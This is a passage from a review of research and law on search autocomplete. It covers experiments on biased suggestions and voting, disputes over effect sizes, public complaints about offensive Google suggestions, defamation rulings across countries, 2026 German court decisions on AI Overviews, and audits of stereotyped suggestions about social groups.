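Epstein and four co-authors also estimate how many votes such a policy could have moved to Clinton in 2016. They start with 138.8 million voters, assume that 20 percent were undecided six months before the election and that 60 to 80 percent of those used search engines for election information, and multiply by 23 percent, a published estimate of how often people click a suggestion. That leaves 3.7 to 5.0 million people. Assuming that 40 percent of them changed sides gives 1.48 to 2 million votes. The 40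 percent is based on the 90-to-10 claim. Using the observed 24 percent instead gives about 0.9 to 1.2 million votes.

Another of their steps probably errs in the opposite direction, because it treats the 23 percent as a share of people when it is a share of searches. Over six months, most people who use a search engine will click a suggestion at some point. The larger uncertainty comes from two assumptions that the experiment provides no evidence about, that Google's suggestions and results both leaned one way throughout and that all other influences on voters cancelled out.

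### From one sitting to an election

Several features of the experiment made preferences easier to shift than they would be in a campaign. Participants had no stake in the result and no earlier opinion to defend. They got nearly all their information from a single search session, with no friends, news or opposing advertisements to contradict it. The researchers asked for their preferences immediately afterwards and did not ask again, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted a day.

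Suggestions and results were also more closely linked than on a real search engine. Someone who searches for "Tim Kaine scandal" on Google may find accusations, denials, a fact-check or an article explaining that there was no scandal. In the experiment, clicking any negative suggestion led to results that favored the opponent. The manuscript describes biased results as an automatic consequence of clicking a biased suggestion, but that was a feature of Kadoodle and needs testing on real search engines.

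The 2018 paper's title says the effect occurs without people's awareness, but the researchers never asked participants whether they had noticed anything odd about the suggestions. They did ask whether anything about the results bothered participants, and in the second run 37.0 percent of those who had seen suggestions gave answers indicating they had noticed bias. Epstein argues that a search engine could disguise the bias by mixing in a few results for the other side, as the institute did in earlier studies, but the suggestion experiment didn't do this. Participants also had to study the list of suggestions, which a person in a hurry might barely see.

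Epstein's main answer to such doubts is that real voters are exposed to biased content repeatedly, so the effect outside the laboratory could be larger. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, tested this with simulations of a search engine, Twitter and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They found that preferences moved further as people saw more content with the same bias. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, published later in 2025, examined exposure on several platforms, using another pair of Australian politicians, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten.

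These studies make it more plausible that small influences accumulate, though all the biased content favored the same side. In a real campaign, a voter who sees ten flattering items about one candidate will usually see some about the other too. Experiments that mixed content favoring each candidate, or that waited a few weeks before asking people how they would vote, would be a better guide to elections.

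### The dispute over search rankings

The voting experiment extends earlier work on the order of search results, and much of the published criticism concerns that earlier work. In 2015 Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, which they call the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein has since told journalists and politicians that the figure reaches 80 percent in some groups.

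In *Watching the watchers*, an article for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Zweig recalculated the results. In the first of the 2015 experiments, 34 people saw results that favoured candidate A, and the number supporting A rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw results that favoured candidate B, and the number supporting B rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the gains, 14 and 1, and divided them by the combined starting support of 31 to get a shift of 48 percent. Zweig objects that anyone who manipulates an election will favour one candidate, so adding the two gains makes no sense. The combined figure also hides how much more easily A gained votes than B. Some of A's advantage may have come from the content of the pages, and Zweig criticises Epstein and Robertson for not using the control group, which saw a balanced order, as a baseline.

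The measure is more problematic with three candidates. Zweig imagines three groups of 600 people, each split evenly among the candidates, in which the favoured candidate rises from 200 votes to 420. The shift is then 110 percent, which can't be a share of any group of voters.

The third of the 2015 studies is the most realistic because it took place in India during the 2014 national election, with more than 2,000 people who knew the candidates. The favoured candidate gained 29 votes among 709 people, 16 among 688 and 32 among 753, a net shift of 2 to 4 percent of participants. The combined measure is 10.6 percent, and Epstein and Robertson reached the better-known figure of about 20 percent by leaving out people who moved against the bias. The 80 percent comes from one of many demographic subgroups, and anyone who examines enough small subgroups will find a large number in one by chance.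 Zweig accepts that ranking has an effect and that 2 to 4 percent could matter in a close election.

The disagreement is partly about wording. In Zweig's view, the 2015 paper was wrong to describe the combined measure as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. With two candidates and an even split, the measure equals the winning margin, according to Epstein's later manuscript. Halving Epstein's percentages for two-candidate experiments therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of people who changed sides.

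Other critics accept the experiments but dispute extrapolating from them to real elections. In Reason's *Does Google Secretly Manipulate Us To Vote for Democrats?*, the statistician Aaron Brown said that people in such studies often give the answer they think the researcher wants, and that people who can be swayed by a few minutes of searching are probably the least likely to vote. He pointed to a study of 61 million Facebook users in 2010, in which the most effective message increased actual voting by only 0.4 percent. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* similarly responds to the Indian study that some undecided voters are harder to sway than others, and that not all of them use search engines to choose a candidate.

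Epstein replied to Brown that people's stated intentions are excellent predictors of their votes, that the estimates were conservative, and that Brown did not appreciate how powerful an influence can be when people can't see it. Stated intentions do predict votes in polls taken close to an election, but the argument is much less convincing for people who have just learned about two foreign politicians. The other two replies do not address Brown's main objection, which is that no one has measured how many votes actually changed.

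### Replications and independent evidence

Epstein's institute has repeated the ranking result several times. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, by Epstein and co-authors from outside the institute, found a shift of 39.0 percent, close to the 37.1 percent found in an earlier experiment. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* reports shifts of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent on three topics other than elections, among people who had no strong opinions beforehand. There is less independent evidence on rankings, but *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* cites Houle, a separate researcher, as showing that search results can influence political views. No team outside Epstein's institute appears to have repeated the suggestion experiments.

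The best independent support for the chain of events in the voting experiment comes from research on how people word their queries. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied people who search in terms that reflect what they already think and get results that match. According to Scientific American, they randomly assigned participants to see results for differently worded queries. People who saw results for "nuclear energy is good" were then more favourable to nuclear energy than people who saw results for "nuclear energy is bad". Those who saw results for caffeine's health benefits were more likely to choose a caffeinated drink afterwards than those who saw results for its risks.

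These experiments did not involve suggestions, but a suggestion can determine the wording of a query. If a person accepts "why are cats evil" instead of typing the neutral question they had in mind, they will probably get different pages and may end up with a different view of cats. The differences in these experiments came from the wording of the search, whereas the researchers arranged Kadoodle's results to favour one side. The drink choice is also a real decision, though a minor one. Researchers have not measured how often a suggestion changes the direction of a query in ordinary use.

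### Suggestions that prompt critical searching

Yamamoto and Yamamoto (2018), in *Query Priming for Promoting Critical Thinking in Web Search*, tested whether suggestions could also steer people towards better results, using words intended to make them think critically about what they read. Participants who saw these suggestions entered more queries and returned to the results page more often. Those with a university education also visited more pages that help people make evidence-based decisions. Less educated participants did not gain in the same way, which is a serious limitation for a method intended to help people who are easily misled.

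The study measured how people searched. More queries and visits are signs of care, but they don't show that participants reached more accurate conclusions. Unlike ordinary autocomplete, the method is meant to change the search rather than predict it. A search service that adopted it would have to decide which topics to encourage scepticism about, and users might object to the suggestions if they noticed them.

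Warnings are an alternative, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* found that telling people a ranking was biased cut the shift from 39.0 to 22.1 percent, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8 percent. People who saw the alerts spent more time on lower results. Leung and Urminsky found that pointing out the bias in people's search terms had only a small effect on their final opinions, and that broader results did more to get them to revise their beliefs. The two findings are compatible, since people more easily distrust a ranking that someone else has rigged than a question they chose themselves. Accepting a suggestion falls between these cases, because the service supplies the words but people feel they made the choice.

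### Stereotyped suggestions and the nearest evidence

Epstein's experiments concern politicians, but the harm that critics mention most often is prejudice. A direct test would show some people stereotyped suggestions about a social group and others neutral ones, then measure both groups' attitudes, preferably some days later. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Trapped in the search box* (2023) measured how hostile search suggestions were but did not test their effect on readers.

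The closest evidence about social groups comes from image search. *Finding the white male (2024)* combines two audits of political image searches with two online experiments. The audits found that women were under-represented. In the experiments, participants who saw skewed results gave lower estimates of the number of women and non-white people in politics. They also rated the chances of candidates from these groups lower and felt that their own voices mattered less. When the researchers altered the results to over-represent these groups, the estimates rose.

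The experiments show that a search display can change what people believe about the world. They did not measure hostility towards women or non-white people, and someone can underestimate how many women hold office without thinking less of them. Suggestions also work differently from pictures. People treat a page of portraits as a sample of politicians and use it to guess at numbers. A suggestion such as "why are women so emotional" looks like a question many others have asked. It might make a prejudice seem normal, or it might strike the reader as ridiculous. Only a test with suggestions could show which reaction is more common.

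Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, studied two tools that give people more than a few words, the answer boxes that a search engine places above its results and spoken answers from a simulated voice assistant. Answers that all had the same bias shifted voting preferences by more than 65 percent on the institute's measure. If voters were evenly split beforehand, a shift of that size would give the favoured candidate about 83 votes in 100.

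The summaries that language models now write above search results are the successors of those boxes. In *AI Summaries in Online Search Influence Users' Attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock results pages. Some pages had a summary stressing the benefits of something, some had one stressing its harms, and some had no summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one moved towards its position, and they moved further when it was at the top of the page than in the middle. In one respect this experiment is better designed than the voting experiment, because comparing pages with and without a summary measures the summary's own effect. The research on suggestions lacks a similar comparison group.

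An autocompletion probably influences readers less than a summary does, because a summary makes an argument and gives reasons, while an autocompletion is usually a fragment that leaves the reader to find out more. Generated suggestions may close some of the gap if they become longer and more like statements.

AI writing assistants resemble autocomplete more closely in form, since they offer to finish what someone has started to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side. Its suggestions shifted the opinions in their posts towards that side, and their own answers in a survey afterwards moved the same way.

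The writing experiment is evidence that text suggested while someone types can change their opinions as well as their writing. But the participants were composing an argument, and people may come to hold a view more firmly once they have put it into words. Stating an opinion as one's own seems to matter to the effect, and people mostly don't do that when they search. Someone who accepts "why are cats evil" has asked a question without taking a side. The result therefore probably sets an upper limit on how much a single search suggestion can change a person's opinions.

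## Reported incidents and court cases

Suggestions that insult social groups or accuse named people have caused the most public anger. The experiments do not cover them, and the evidence about them comes from complaints. Some people published screenshots of suggestions they found insulting or rigged, and others sued after finding an accusation beside their own name. Nearly all the well-known complaints concern Google.

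### Four public complaints

In October 2013 UN Women, the United Nations body for women's rights, published four posters that each placed a Google search box over a woman's mouth. The advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai designed them from searches that UN Women (2013) dates to 9 March that year. Google had completed "women should" with "stay at home" and "be slaves", according to NBC Los Angeles. Women's Agenda's *Women shouldn’t have rights and other ugly attitudes that still prevail* also lists "have rights", "vote" and "work" as suggestions for "women shouldn't", and "be put in their place" and "be disciplined" for "women need to".

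UN Women treated the lists as a measure of public opinion. Nanette Braun, speaking for the organisation, told the German broadcaster DW that search engines show how much prejudice against women remains. Search Engine Land's *Are Google Searches The Best Way To Highlight Discrimination Against Women?* questioned the method, with some reason. The suggestions for "women cannot" included "drive", "be bishops" and "speak in church". Some of the people who made those searches were probably reading about Saudi Arabia, which barred women from driving until 2018, the Church of England's dispute over women bishops, or a passage in the New Testament. "Women should be slaves" is harder to explain that way. In its announcement, UN Women invited a public discussion and made no requests of Google.

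On 9 June 2016, during the American presidential campaign, the YouTube news channel SourceFed released a video comparing suggestions from three search engines. For "hillary clinton cri", Google followed the candidate's name with "crime reform", "crisis" and "criticizes obama 2008", whereas Bing and Yahoo suggested "crimes". The host, Matt Lieberman, said Google was altering its suggestions to help Clinton's campaign. According to Mediaite's *Viral Video Accuses Google of Manipulating Search Recommendations to Help Hillary Clinton*, the video had ten million views on Facebook and its evidence was "surprisingly sound".

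Google (2016) replied that its algorithm avoids completing any person's name with offensive or disparaging terms. Graves (2016) tested other names for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Did Google adjust its autocomplete algorithm to hide Hillary Clinton's problems?* "Casey Anthony cri" and "George Zimmerman cri" produced no suggestions, although both people had been tried for murder and acquitted in well-known cases. "Donald Trump fraud" also produced none. The rule had gaps, since "Donald Trump rac" brought up suggestions that Graves considered arguably offensive. PolitiFact rated the accusation "Mostly False".

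SourceFed showed that Google's suggestions differed from its rivals', but a rule that protects everyone would produce the same difference. Distinguishing such a rule from favouritism requires testing the same accusation with many names, with similar numbers of people searching for each. Graves tried only a handful of names and had no search counts. The results still fit Google's explanation better than SourceFed's, because a company trying to help Clinton had no reason to protect Zimmerman or Trump. In late September, while Trump was still accusing Google of favouritism, Fortune (2016) typed the same letters and got the opposite of what SourceFed had reported.

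In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote in The Guardian about typing "are jews" into Google. *It's the Equivalent of Going Into a Library and Asking a Librarian* (2016), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, quotes the result. Google suggested asking whether Jews are a race, white, Christians or evil. Cadwalladr wrote of the last suggestion, "It's not a question I've ever thought of asking."

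Google removed the autocomplete suggestions "are jews evil" and "are women evil", which had attracted the most attention, and told The Guardian that it had acted within hours of hearing about them. The similar suggestion "are muslims bad" remained, according to CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016). In 2017, Google introduced broader rules and a form for reporting suggestions.

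Cadwalladr's account is a clear example of autocomplete suggesting a question the user did not have in mind. It doesn't fit Google's later description of autocomplete as a tool for finishing searches people already intend. But it is one journalist's experience, and it doesn't show how many other people saw the suggestions or what they thought of them.

On 13 July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. About two weeks later, people posted screenshots in which typing "assassination attempt of" into Google brought up suggestions for attacks on other figures, such as Ronald Reagan, but not the one on Trump. Donald Trump Jr. called this intentional election interference. Elon Musk posted a screenshot in which Google suggested "president donald duck" for "president donald".

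Google said that nobody had removed the Trump suggestion by hand. Its systems block suggestions associated with political violence, and it said those protections were out of date. It blamed the "president donald" list on a separate fault that also affected the names of other presidents and Vice President Kamala Harris. It then began to correct both problems.

The explanation about political violence is plausible. Before 13 July, suggesting "assassination attempt of trump" would have shown the idea of killing a candidate to people who had typed something neutral. Afterwards the same words described the biggest news story in the country, but a rule written before the shooting would have kept blocking them. Searches for the shooting must also have been extremely common, so low popularity can't explain the missing suggestion, as it might have for "hillary clinton crimes". Outsiders can't check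 whether the mistake was innocent, because a missing suggestion looks the same whether an outdated rule or an employee removed it.

### What a screenshot can establish

A screenshot records the suggestions on one screen at one moment, and someone else who types the same words may see a different list because suggestions depend on place, time and user. Reporters at HuffPost tried the UN Women phrases and got several of the suggestions, but not all. TNW's *These UN ads use Google autocomplete to show many people think women* (2013) reports that the posters used American searches and that its writer found similar sexism on Google's Singapore site. The date of the searches is also in doubt, since Women's Agenda places them in September and UN Women in March.

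Complainants also choose what to type, and an opening such as "women cannot" can be completed with little except a generalisation about women. UN Women's posters showed only some of the suggestions that Google returned, and the campaign would not have used a harmless list. This is legitimate in a campaign, but nobody can tell from the posters what proportion of searches about women produce an insult. To measure that proportion, researchers have to fix their prefixes in advance and count every suggestion returned.

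Publicizing a complaint about a suggestion can make the phrase more popular, unless the service removes the suggestion. After a poster or viral video draws attention to one, far more people read it in the news than saw it in a search box. Some of them type the words to see for themselves, and their searches enter the query log.

Courts face the same problem with screenshots, but the company can challenge the claimant's evidence. Judges also have to explain why they consider a suggestion harmful, which campaigners and journalists rarely do.

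### The German ruling of 2013

The most detailed of these judgments is *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), from Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH). R.S., as the judgment calls him, was the founder and chairman of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics online through network marketing. In May 2010 he found that typing his name into google.de brought up his full name followed by "Scientology" in one suggestion and "Betrug" (fraud) in another. He said that he had no connection with Scientology and had committed no fraud, and that no search result linked him to either.

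R.S. and the company obtained an interim injunction on 12 May 2010. The suggestions disappeared after Google's German representative received the injunction on 27 May. Google refused to accept it as final, so the claimants sued for a permanent ban and their legal costs. R.S. also asked for compensation.

The claimants lost twice in Cologne. The appeal judges held that the suggestions made no statement about R.S. They reasoned that an ordinary user would learn from the list only that earlier users had typed those words together, or that the words appeared together on some web page. Because that was true, they said, R.S. had to put up with it. The claimants had submitted a survey of how people understand such suggestions and had asked the court to commission an expert opinion poll. The judges declined to commission one because they considered themselves average users, whose understanding was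 at issue.

The BGH overturned that decision on 14 May 2013, holding that the words had a clear enough meaning. The German public has definite ideas about Scientology, and putting its name after a person's name suggests a connection. The Cologne judges had thought "fraud" too vague to mean anything in particular. The BGH accepted that a layperson wouldn't have a precise criminal offence in mind, but held that the word at least accuses someone of taking advantage of others in a morally blameworthy way.

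The harder question was whether the words amounted to a statement about R.S. Here the BGH relied on what people expect of a search engine. Google designs its suggestions to be useful so that they attract users, who in turn attract advertisers. It displays combinations that many people have searched for on the assumption that they reflect a real relationship between the words, and this assumption is often right. Users therefore expect a suggestion to have something to do with the name they typed, or at least think it possible. The BGH concluded that the two suggestions expressed a factual link between R.S. and Scientology or fraud.

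This reasoning describes readers more realistically than the Cologne judgment did, but its last step needs more support, because a suggestion can make a link seem possible without stating that it exists. A person who sees "fraud" after a name may conclude that the man is a fraudster, that others have wondered whether he is, or that he was once a victim of fraud. The BGH had no more evidence than the Cologne judges about which reading is common, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothetical user.

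The BGH next held that the suggestions were Google's own content. Users had supplied the searches, but Google's program analysed them, joined the words and offered the result. The legal exemptions for companies that merely transmit or store other people's information therefore didn't apply. The court still had to weigh Google's interests, including freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, against those of R.S. It found that R.S.'s interests outweighed Google's because it had to assume at that stage that the link was false, and nobody has to tolerate false statements of fact.

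Although the BGH called the suggestions Google's own content, it did not make Google liable from the moment they appeared. It reasoned that developing and running the software was lawful and that a defamatory combination arises only when users search in a certain way, so Google could be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions. The court said that checking every suggestion in advance would make the service impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, but it thought a preventive filter might be necessary and workable for some material, such as child pornography. Google's duty to check begins when it learns of a violation. Once the person concerned has pointed one out, Google must also prevent such violations in future.

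The BGH sent the case back to Cologne, where the appeal court applied the rule literally in April 2014. Google had displayed both suggestions, but R.S. won on "Scientology" because Google had at first refused to remove it. He lost on "fraud" because Google had removed it promptly after the first complaint. He received no compensation, since the eventual removal of "Scientology" had limited the damage.

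Some German lawyers thought the compromise balanced the interests of the person named, the company and other users. Others saw a contradiction, because German courts had developed the duty to act on notice for companies that host other people's content, and the BGH had just held that the suggestions were Google's own content. Another worry is that Google can avoid any risk by deleting whatever people complain about, including suggestions that are true.

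### Rulings in other countries

Courts elsewhere have disagreed with one another, and several claimants who won at first lost later.

| Place | Words suggested with the claimant's name | Decision | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2010 | "rapist", "satanist", "rape", "prison" | Google must stop suggesting them | France's highest court took Google's side in a different case in 2013 |
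| Milan, 2011 | "conman", "fraud" | Google must remove them | Google won a different Italian case in 2013 |
| Tokyo, 2013 | Crimes he had not committed | Google must change the list and pay 300,000 yen, about $3,100 | The Tokyo High Court reversed this in 2014 |
| Hong Kong, 2014 | "triad" | The claim can proceed | The ruling settled only that preliminary point |
| South Australia, 2015 | "psychic stalker" | Google must pay A$100,000, for search results as well as the suggestion | The appeal court upheld the judgment in 2017 |
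| Victoria, 2016 | Words linking him to organised crime | The appeal court stopped the claim | Australia's High Court revived it in 2018 |

French courts were the first to rule against Google in a series of cases. *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* (Kayser-Bril, 2020), a review for AlgorithmWatch, describes a Paris judgment of late 2009 against Google for adding "fraud" to a company's name. A Belgian court had decided a similar dispute in Google's favour in 2007. The 2010 Paris case was harder than R.S.'s because the claimant had been convicted of corrupting a minor and was appealing. The suggestions related to a real criminal case but included accusations the conviction did not cover.

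In February 2013 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned a Paris ruling against Google. The Paris courts had agreed with an insurance company, Lyonnaise de Garantie, that Google insulted it by suggesting the word "escroc" (crook) after its name. The Court of Cassation held that because an automatic process had put the words together, Google had no intention of saying them or of giving them any meaning beyond their appearance side by side. Three months later Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reached almost the opposite conclusion about autocomplete. French law on public insults requires an intent to express the words, whereas a German claimant seeking only an injunction doesn't have to prove fault.

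The two Italian rulings differ in the same way. In 2011 the Milan judges treated Google as responsible for the link between the businessman's name and "conman" because its software had produced it. The 2013 court stressed that the software merely analysed the popularity of users' searches. Dispute Resolution Germany's *Federal Supreme Court* (2013) noted that Google had won in Italy and lost in Japan within a few weeks.

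The Hong Kong claimant was Albert Yeung, the chairman of a large entertainment and property group. The judge allowed his lawsuit to go ahead, finding it arguable that Google was a publisher of the suggestions because it had designed the system that selected and presented them. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed Yeung.

Janice Duffy obtained the strongest result for a claimant when she sued Google in South Australia over search results and the autocompletion "janice duffy psychic stalker". Google had been slow to act after learning of the material, so the outcome resembles the German rule. The other Australian claimant, Michael Trkulja, had survived a shooting in a Melbourne restaurant and objected to pages and suggestions that associated him with the city's criminals. In 2018 the High Court decided only that some of this material could convey a defamatory meaning. The A$200,000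 that Trkulja had won from Google in 2012 concerned image and web results, although commentators sometimes list that award among the autocomplete cases.

In 2022, another High Court decision held that Google does not publish a newspaper article by linking to it in ordinary search results. The case did not involve suggestions, and its reasoning may not help Google in cases that do, because Google itself displays the words of a suggestion, whereas a link leads to words on someone else's page.

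In the United States, claimants face a much higher barrier. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied the section to a claim by Colin O'Kroley, whose name had appeared in a Google result directly after the words "indecency with a child". The words came from an unrelated legal case on the same page, and Google's software had shortened the text so that the two ran together. The court held that this automatic editing did not make Google the author.

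An autocompletion from the query log fits that reasoning fairly well, because users supplied the words. But Section 230 doesn't protect material that a service itself helps to create, so it is less certain to protect a suggestion that Google assembled from parts of several searches. American claimants have also sued on other grounds. Beverly Stayart sued Google, arguing that it was exploiting her name commercially by suggesting "levitra", an erectile dysfunction drug, after "bev stayart". A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013, reasoning that the phrase had become a matter of public interest, partly through Stayart's earlier lawsuit against Yahoo.

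### What the judgments prove about harm

The judgments are good evidence that suggestions have attached false and damaging words to real people, but weaker evidence of the effects. In deciding whether someone's reputation was injured, a court usually considers what the words mean to an ordinary reader and doesn't require proof that particular readers believed them. R.S., for example, did not have to identify a lost customer. The awards are also a poor guide to the size of the injury, because the Tokyo award was small and the High Court reversed it, while Duffy's covered several search results as well as the suggestion.

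The number of rulings doesn't show how often such suggestions appear, because suing a large company takes money and persistence, and many disputes end without a judgment. According to Kayser-Bril, Google Poland agreed in 2016 to remove suggestions about one person just before the proceedings began. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, went to court in Hamburg over 43 suggestions, including "escort" and "prostitute". The parties settled in January 2015 after Google deleted them. By then, press coverage of the lawsuit had introduced many people to the rumour, so some of the damage to her reputation must have come from the news rather than the suggestions.

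Defamation law also leaves out most of the public complaints described above, because it protects identifiable people and companies. A suggestion such as "are jews evil" names nobody who could sue. The legal record therefore contains almost nothing on stereotyped suggestions about whole groups, however much harm they may do. French anti-racist groups, including SOS Racisme, found another approach when Google suggested "juif" (Jewish) after the names of celebrities. They argued that the suggestions amounted to an ethnic register, which French law forbids. The parties settled in 2012, and Google agreed to remove the word.

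### Who is speaking

Courts have disagreed mainly about whether Google makes a statement when it displays a suggestion or only passes on what users have typed. In every case that AlgorithmWatch reviewed, Google argued that suggestions resulted automatically from user behaviour and that it had no control over them. Kayser-Bril reports that most judges noticed that Google could remove pornographic suggestions whenever it wanted.

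The judges had a point. Google's ranking and filtering rules shape the list, so it isn't a neutral record of what people search for, even if no employee has seen it. Google's reply to SourceFed also makes the 2009 argument hard to maintain, because by saying it keeps disparaging terms away from people's names, Google claimed a good deal of control over the list.

Controlling a list of suggestions doesn't make every item on it an assertion. A library chooses its books without endorsing all of them. Many suggestions are also questions, or fragments that could begin several different questions. The Court of Cassation fully accepted this point when it held that Google had not intended to express anything. A serious drawback of its approach is that a person falsely linked to a crime has no remedy as long as the process is automatic, even if they lose their job because of the suggestion.

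The German rule mostly avoids the question of whether a machine can speak. Once someone has notified Google and the company knows a suggestion is false, continuing to display it is the company's choice. The drawback is that the suggestion stays visible until the person concerned notices it. R.S. found his only because he or someone else typed his name.

The courts disagreed partly about how readers understand suggestions, and a survey could help settle that. If most people take "fraud" after a name as an accusation, the BGH's view is right. If most take it as a record of what other people have searched for, the Cologne judges were closer to the truth. The answer may also differ between people who know how autocomplete works and people who don't.

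### The 2026 rulings on AI Overviews

The same dispute has returned over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's language model writes above search results. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court ruled on a case that began with a search suggestion. The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the company's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam), according to a comparison of recent rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an overview that began with "yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices.

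According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), the overviews displayed on 20 and 26 January included accusations that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, sent unexpected bills for services such as business listings after supposed telephone calls, and changed names to avoid identification. The overviews also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source listed was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text.

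Google defended itself much as it had in the autocomplete cases. It argued that it displayed other people's information automatically, had not adopted that information as its own, and was liable only for obvious violations brought to its attention. It also argued that users know to check what an AI system tells them and can follow the links.

The Munich judges held that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly liable for them. The summaries had their own wording and structure, with headings such as "typical scams" and advice on what to do. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges added that narrower liability would leave the victims with nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims. They compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. German law allows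 such readers to take a self-contained statement at face value.

Google relied on the BGH's 2013 ruling, which would have limited its duty to cases it had been told about. The Munich judges distinguished the two features because the publishers were suing over a text that weighed the search results and formulated "its own answer (not a question)", rather than over the suggested word "scam". They reasoned that Google could check such a text against its sources without contacting anyone, and that people can use a search engine well without such texts. The judges left open whether Google should be liable only after notice, because the publishers had notified it. They rejected any rule that would limit the duty to obvious violations.

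PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the court rejected two of the publishers' complaints, one of them about a debt collection agency, because the alleged link was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time it repeats any of the other claims and must pay 80 percent of the court costs. The judgment is interim and can be appealed. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford University law blog, Vetrugno (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

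A few days later a regional court in Berlin took a different view (LG Berlin II, 2026). It heard a trademark claim from a perfume company whose brand names appeared in AI answers about cheaper imitations. Like the Munich publishers, the company argued that the search engine's operator controlled the algorithms and created new content. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Berlin judges regarded the answers as a new format for search results and found that the operator had no decisive influence over their content. They thought an average user would recognise that the system was collecting information from other sites.

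The Berlin case was about the use of brand names and the Munich case was about invented accusations, so the rulings are less contradictory than they look. But they rest on conflicting assumptions about readers. The Munich judges thought that people have no reason to check an overview, while the Berlin judges thought that people understand it as a digest of other sources. The Cologne judges and the BGH had the same kind of disagreement in 2012 and 2013. Both times, there was no study of real users to settle the question. A Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the claim because the text in question was not false.

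The Munich case also shows how a suggestion can matter whether or not anyone sues over it. A person who typed only the publisher's name might have gone to its shop, while someone who accepted the suggestion "scam" got results that appeared to confirm it. In Epstein's voting experiment, the researchers paired a negative suggestion with negative results. Here a real search engine had made a similar connection on its own, although nothing in the judgment indicates how many people followed it or whether it reduced sales.

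None of these rulings concerned a generated suggestion, and the courts' reasons for leniency may not apply to one. The BGH did not require Google to check suggestions in advance, partly because a defamatory combination arises only from what users type. If a language model adds "fraud" to a name that nobody has searched for with that word, the combination does not come from users, and the case would be closer to the one in Munich, which involved invented claims. Google could still argue that a suggestion is a question and that the Munich judges treated questions differently from answers. That defence would be strongest for a single word after a name and weaker for full sentences that assume an accusation is true.

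## Audits of suggestions about social groups

Researchers who audit a search engine choose the groups and the wording of their searches in advance and count every suggestion, unlike the complainants in the previous section. They can then calculate what share of the suggestions are insulting and whether that share is higher for some groups than for others.

Most of these audits use question stems, which are prefixes with a blank for the name of a group, such as "why are X so". Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, used that stem on Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo to collect about 2,000 stereotypes about 274 social groups. They wanted material for studying language models and discarded the neutral suggestions, so their collection can't show how common stereotypes were among the suggestions. Later auditors reused the stem and many of the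 groups.

People mostly use the wording "why are X so" to complain about a group and rarely to ask about its ordinary traits, so auditors who test it should expect many negative suggestions whatever the group. Comparisons between groups, search engines or years are more informative, because the wording biases both sides by roughly the same amount.

### From a stem to a coded result

*A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) covers 146 social groups in eight categories, including age, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. To collect suggestions about millennials, one of these groups, a script sent "why are millennials so" to Google's autocomplete service in November 2023. The script posed as an anonymous user, which kept anyone's search history from affecting the suggestions.

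The researchers then excluded suggestions that strayed from the question. For the stem about schoolgirls, for example, one suggestion was about why teenagers are so depressed. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, classify the sentiment of each remaining question as positive, neutral or negative. It rated the five suggestions below as negative. The last column shows whether each suggestion attributes a generalised trait to the group, which is a stricter test.

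| why are millennials so … | GPT-4's rating | Generalised trait? |
|---|---|---|
| soft | negative | yes |
| difficult to work with | negative | yes |
| hard to work with | negative | yes, the same one again |
| lonely | negative | arguably not |
| poor | negative | no, a circumstance |

In a hypothetical case where Google displayed ten suggestions for this stem and the other five were neutral, the negative share would be 5 of 10, or 50 percent. Merging the two suggestions about work would make it 4 of 9, or 44 percent. Someone who asks why millennials are so poor may be worried about rents, so a stricter count might include only generalised traits, which would leave 2 of 9, or 22 percent.

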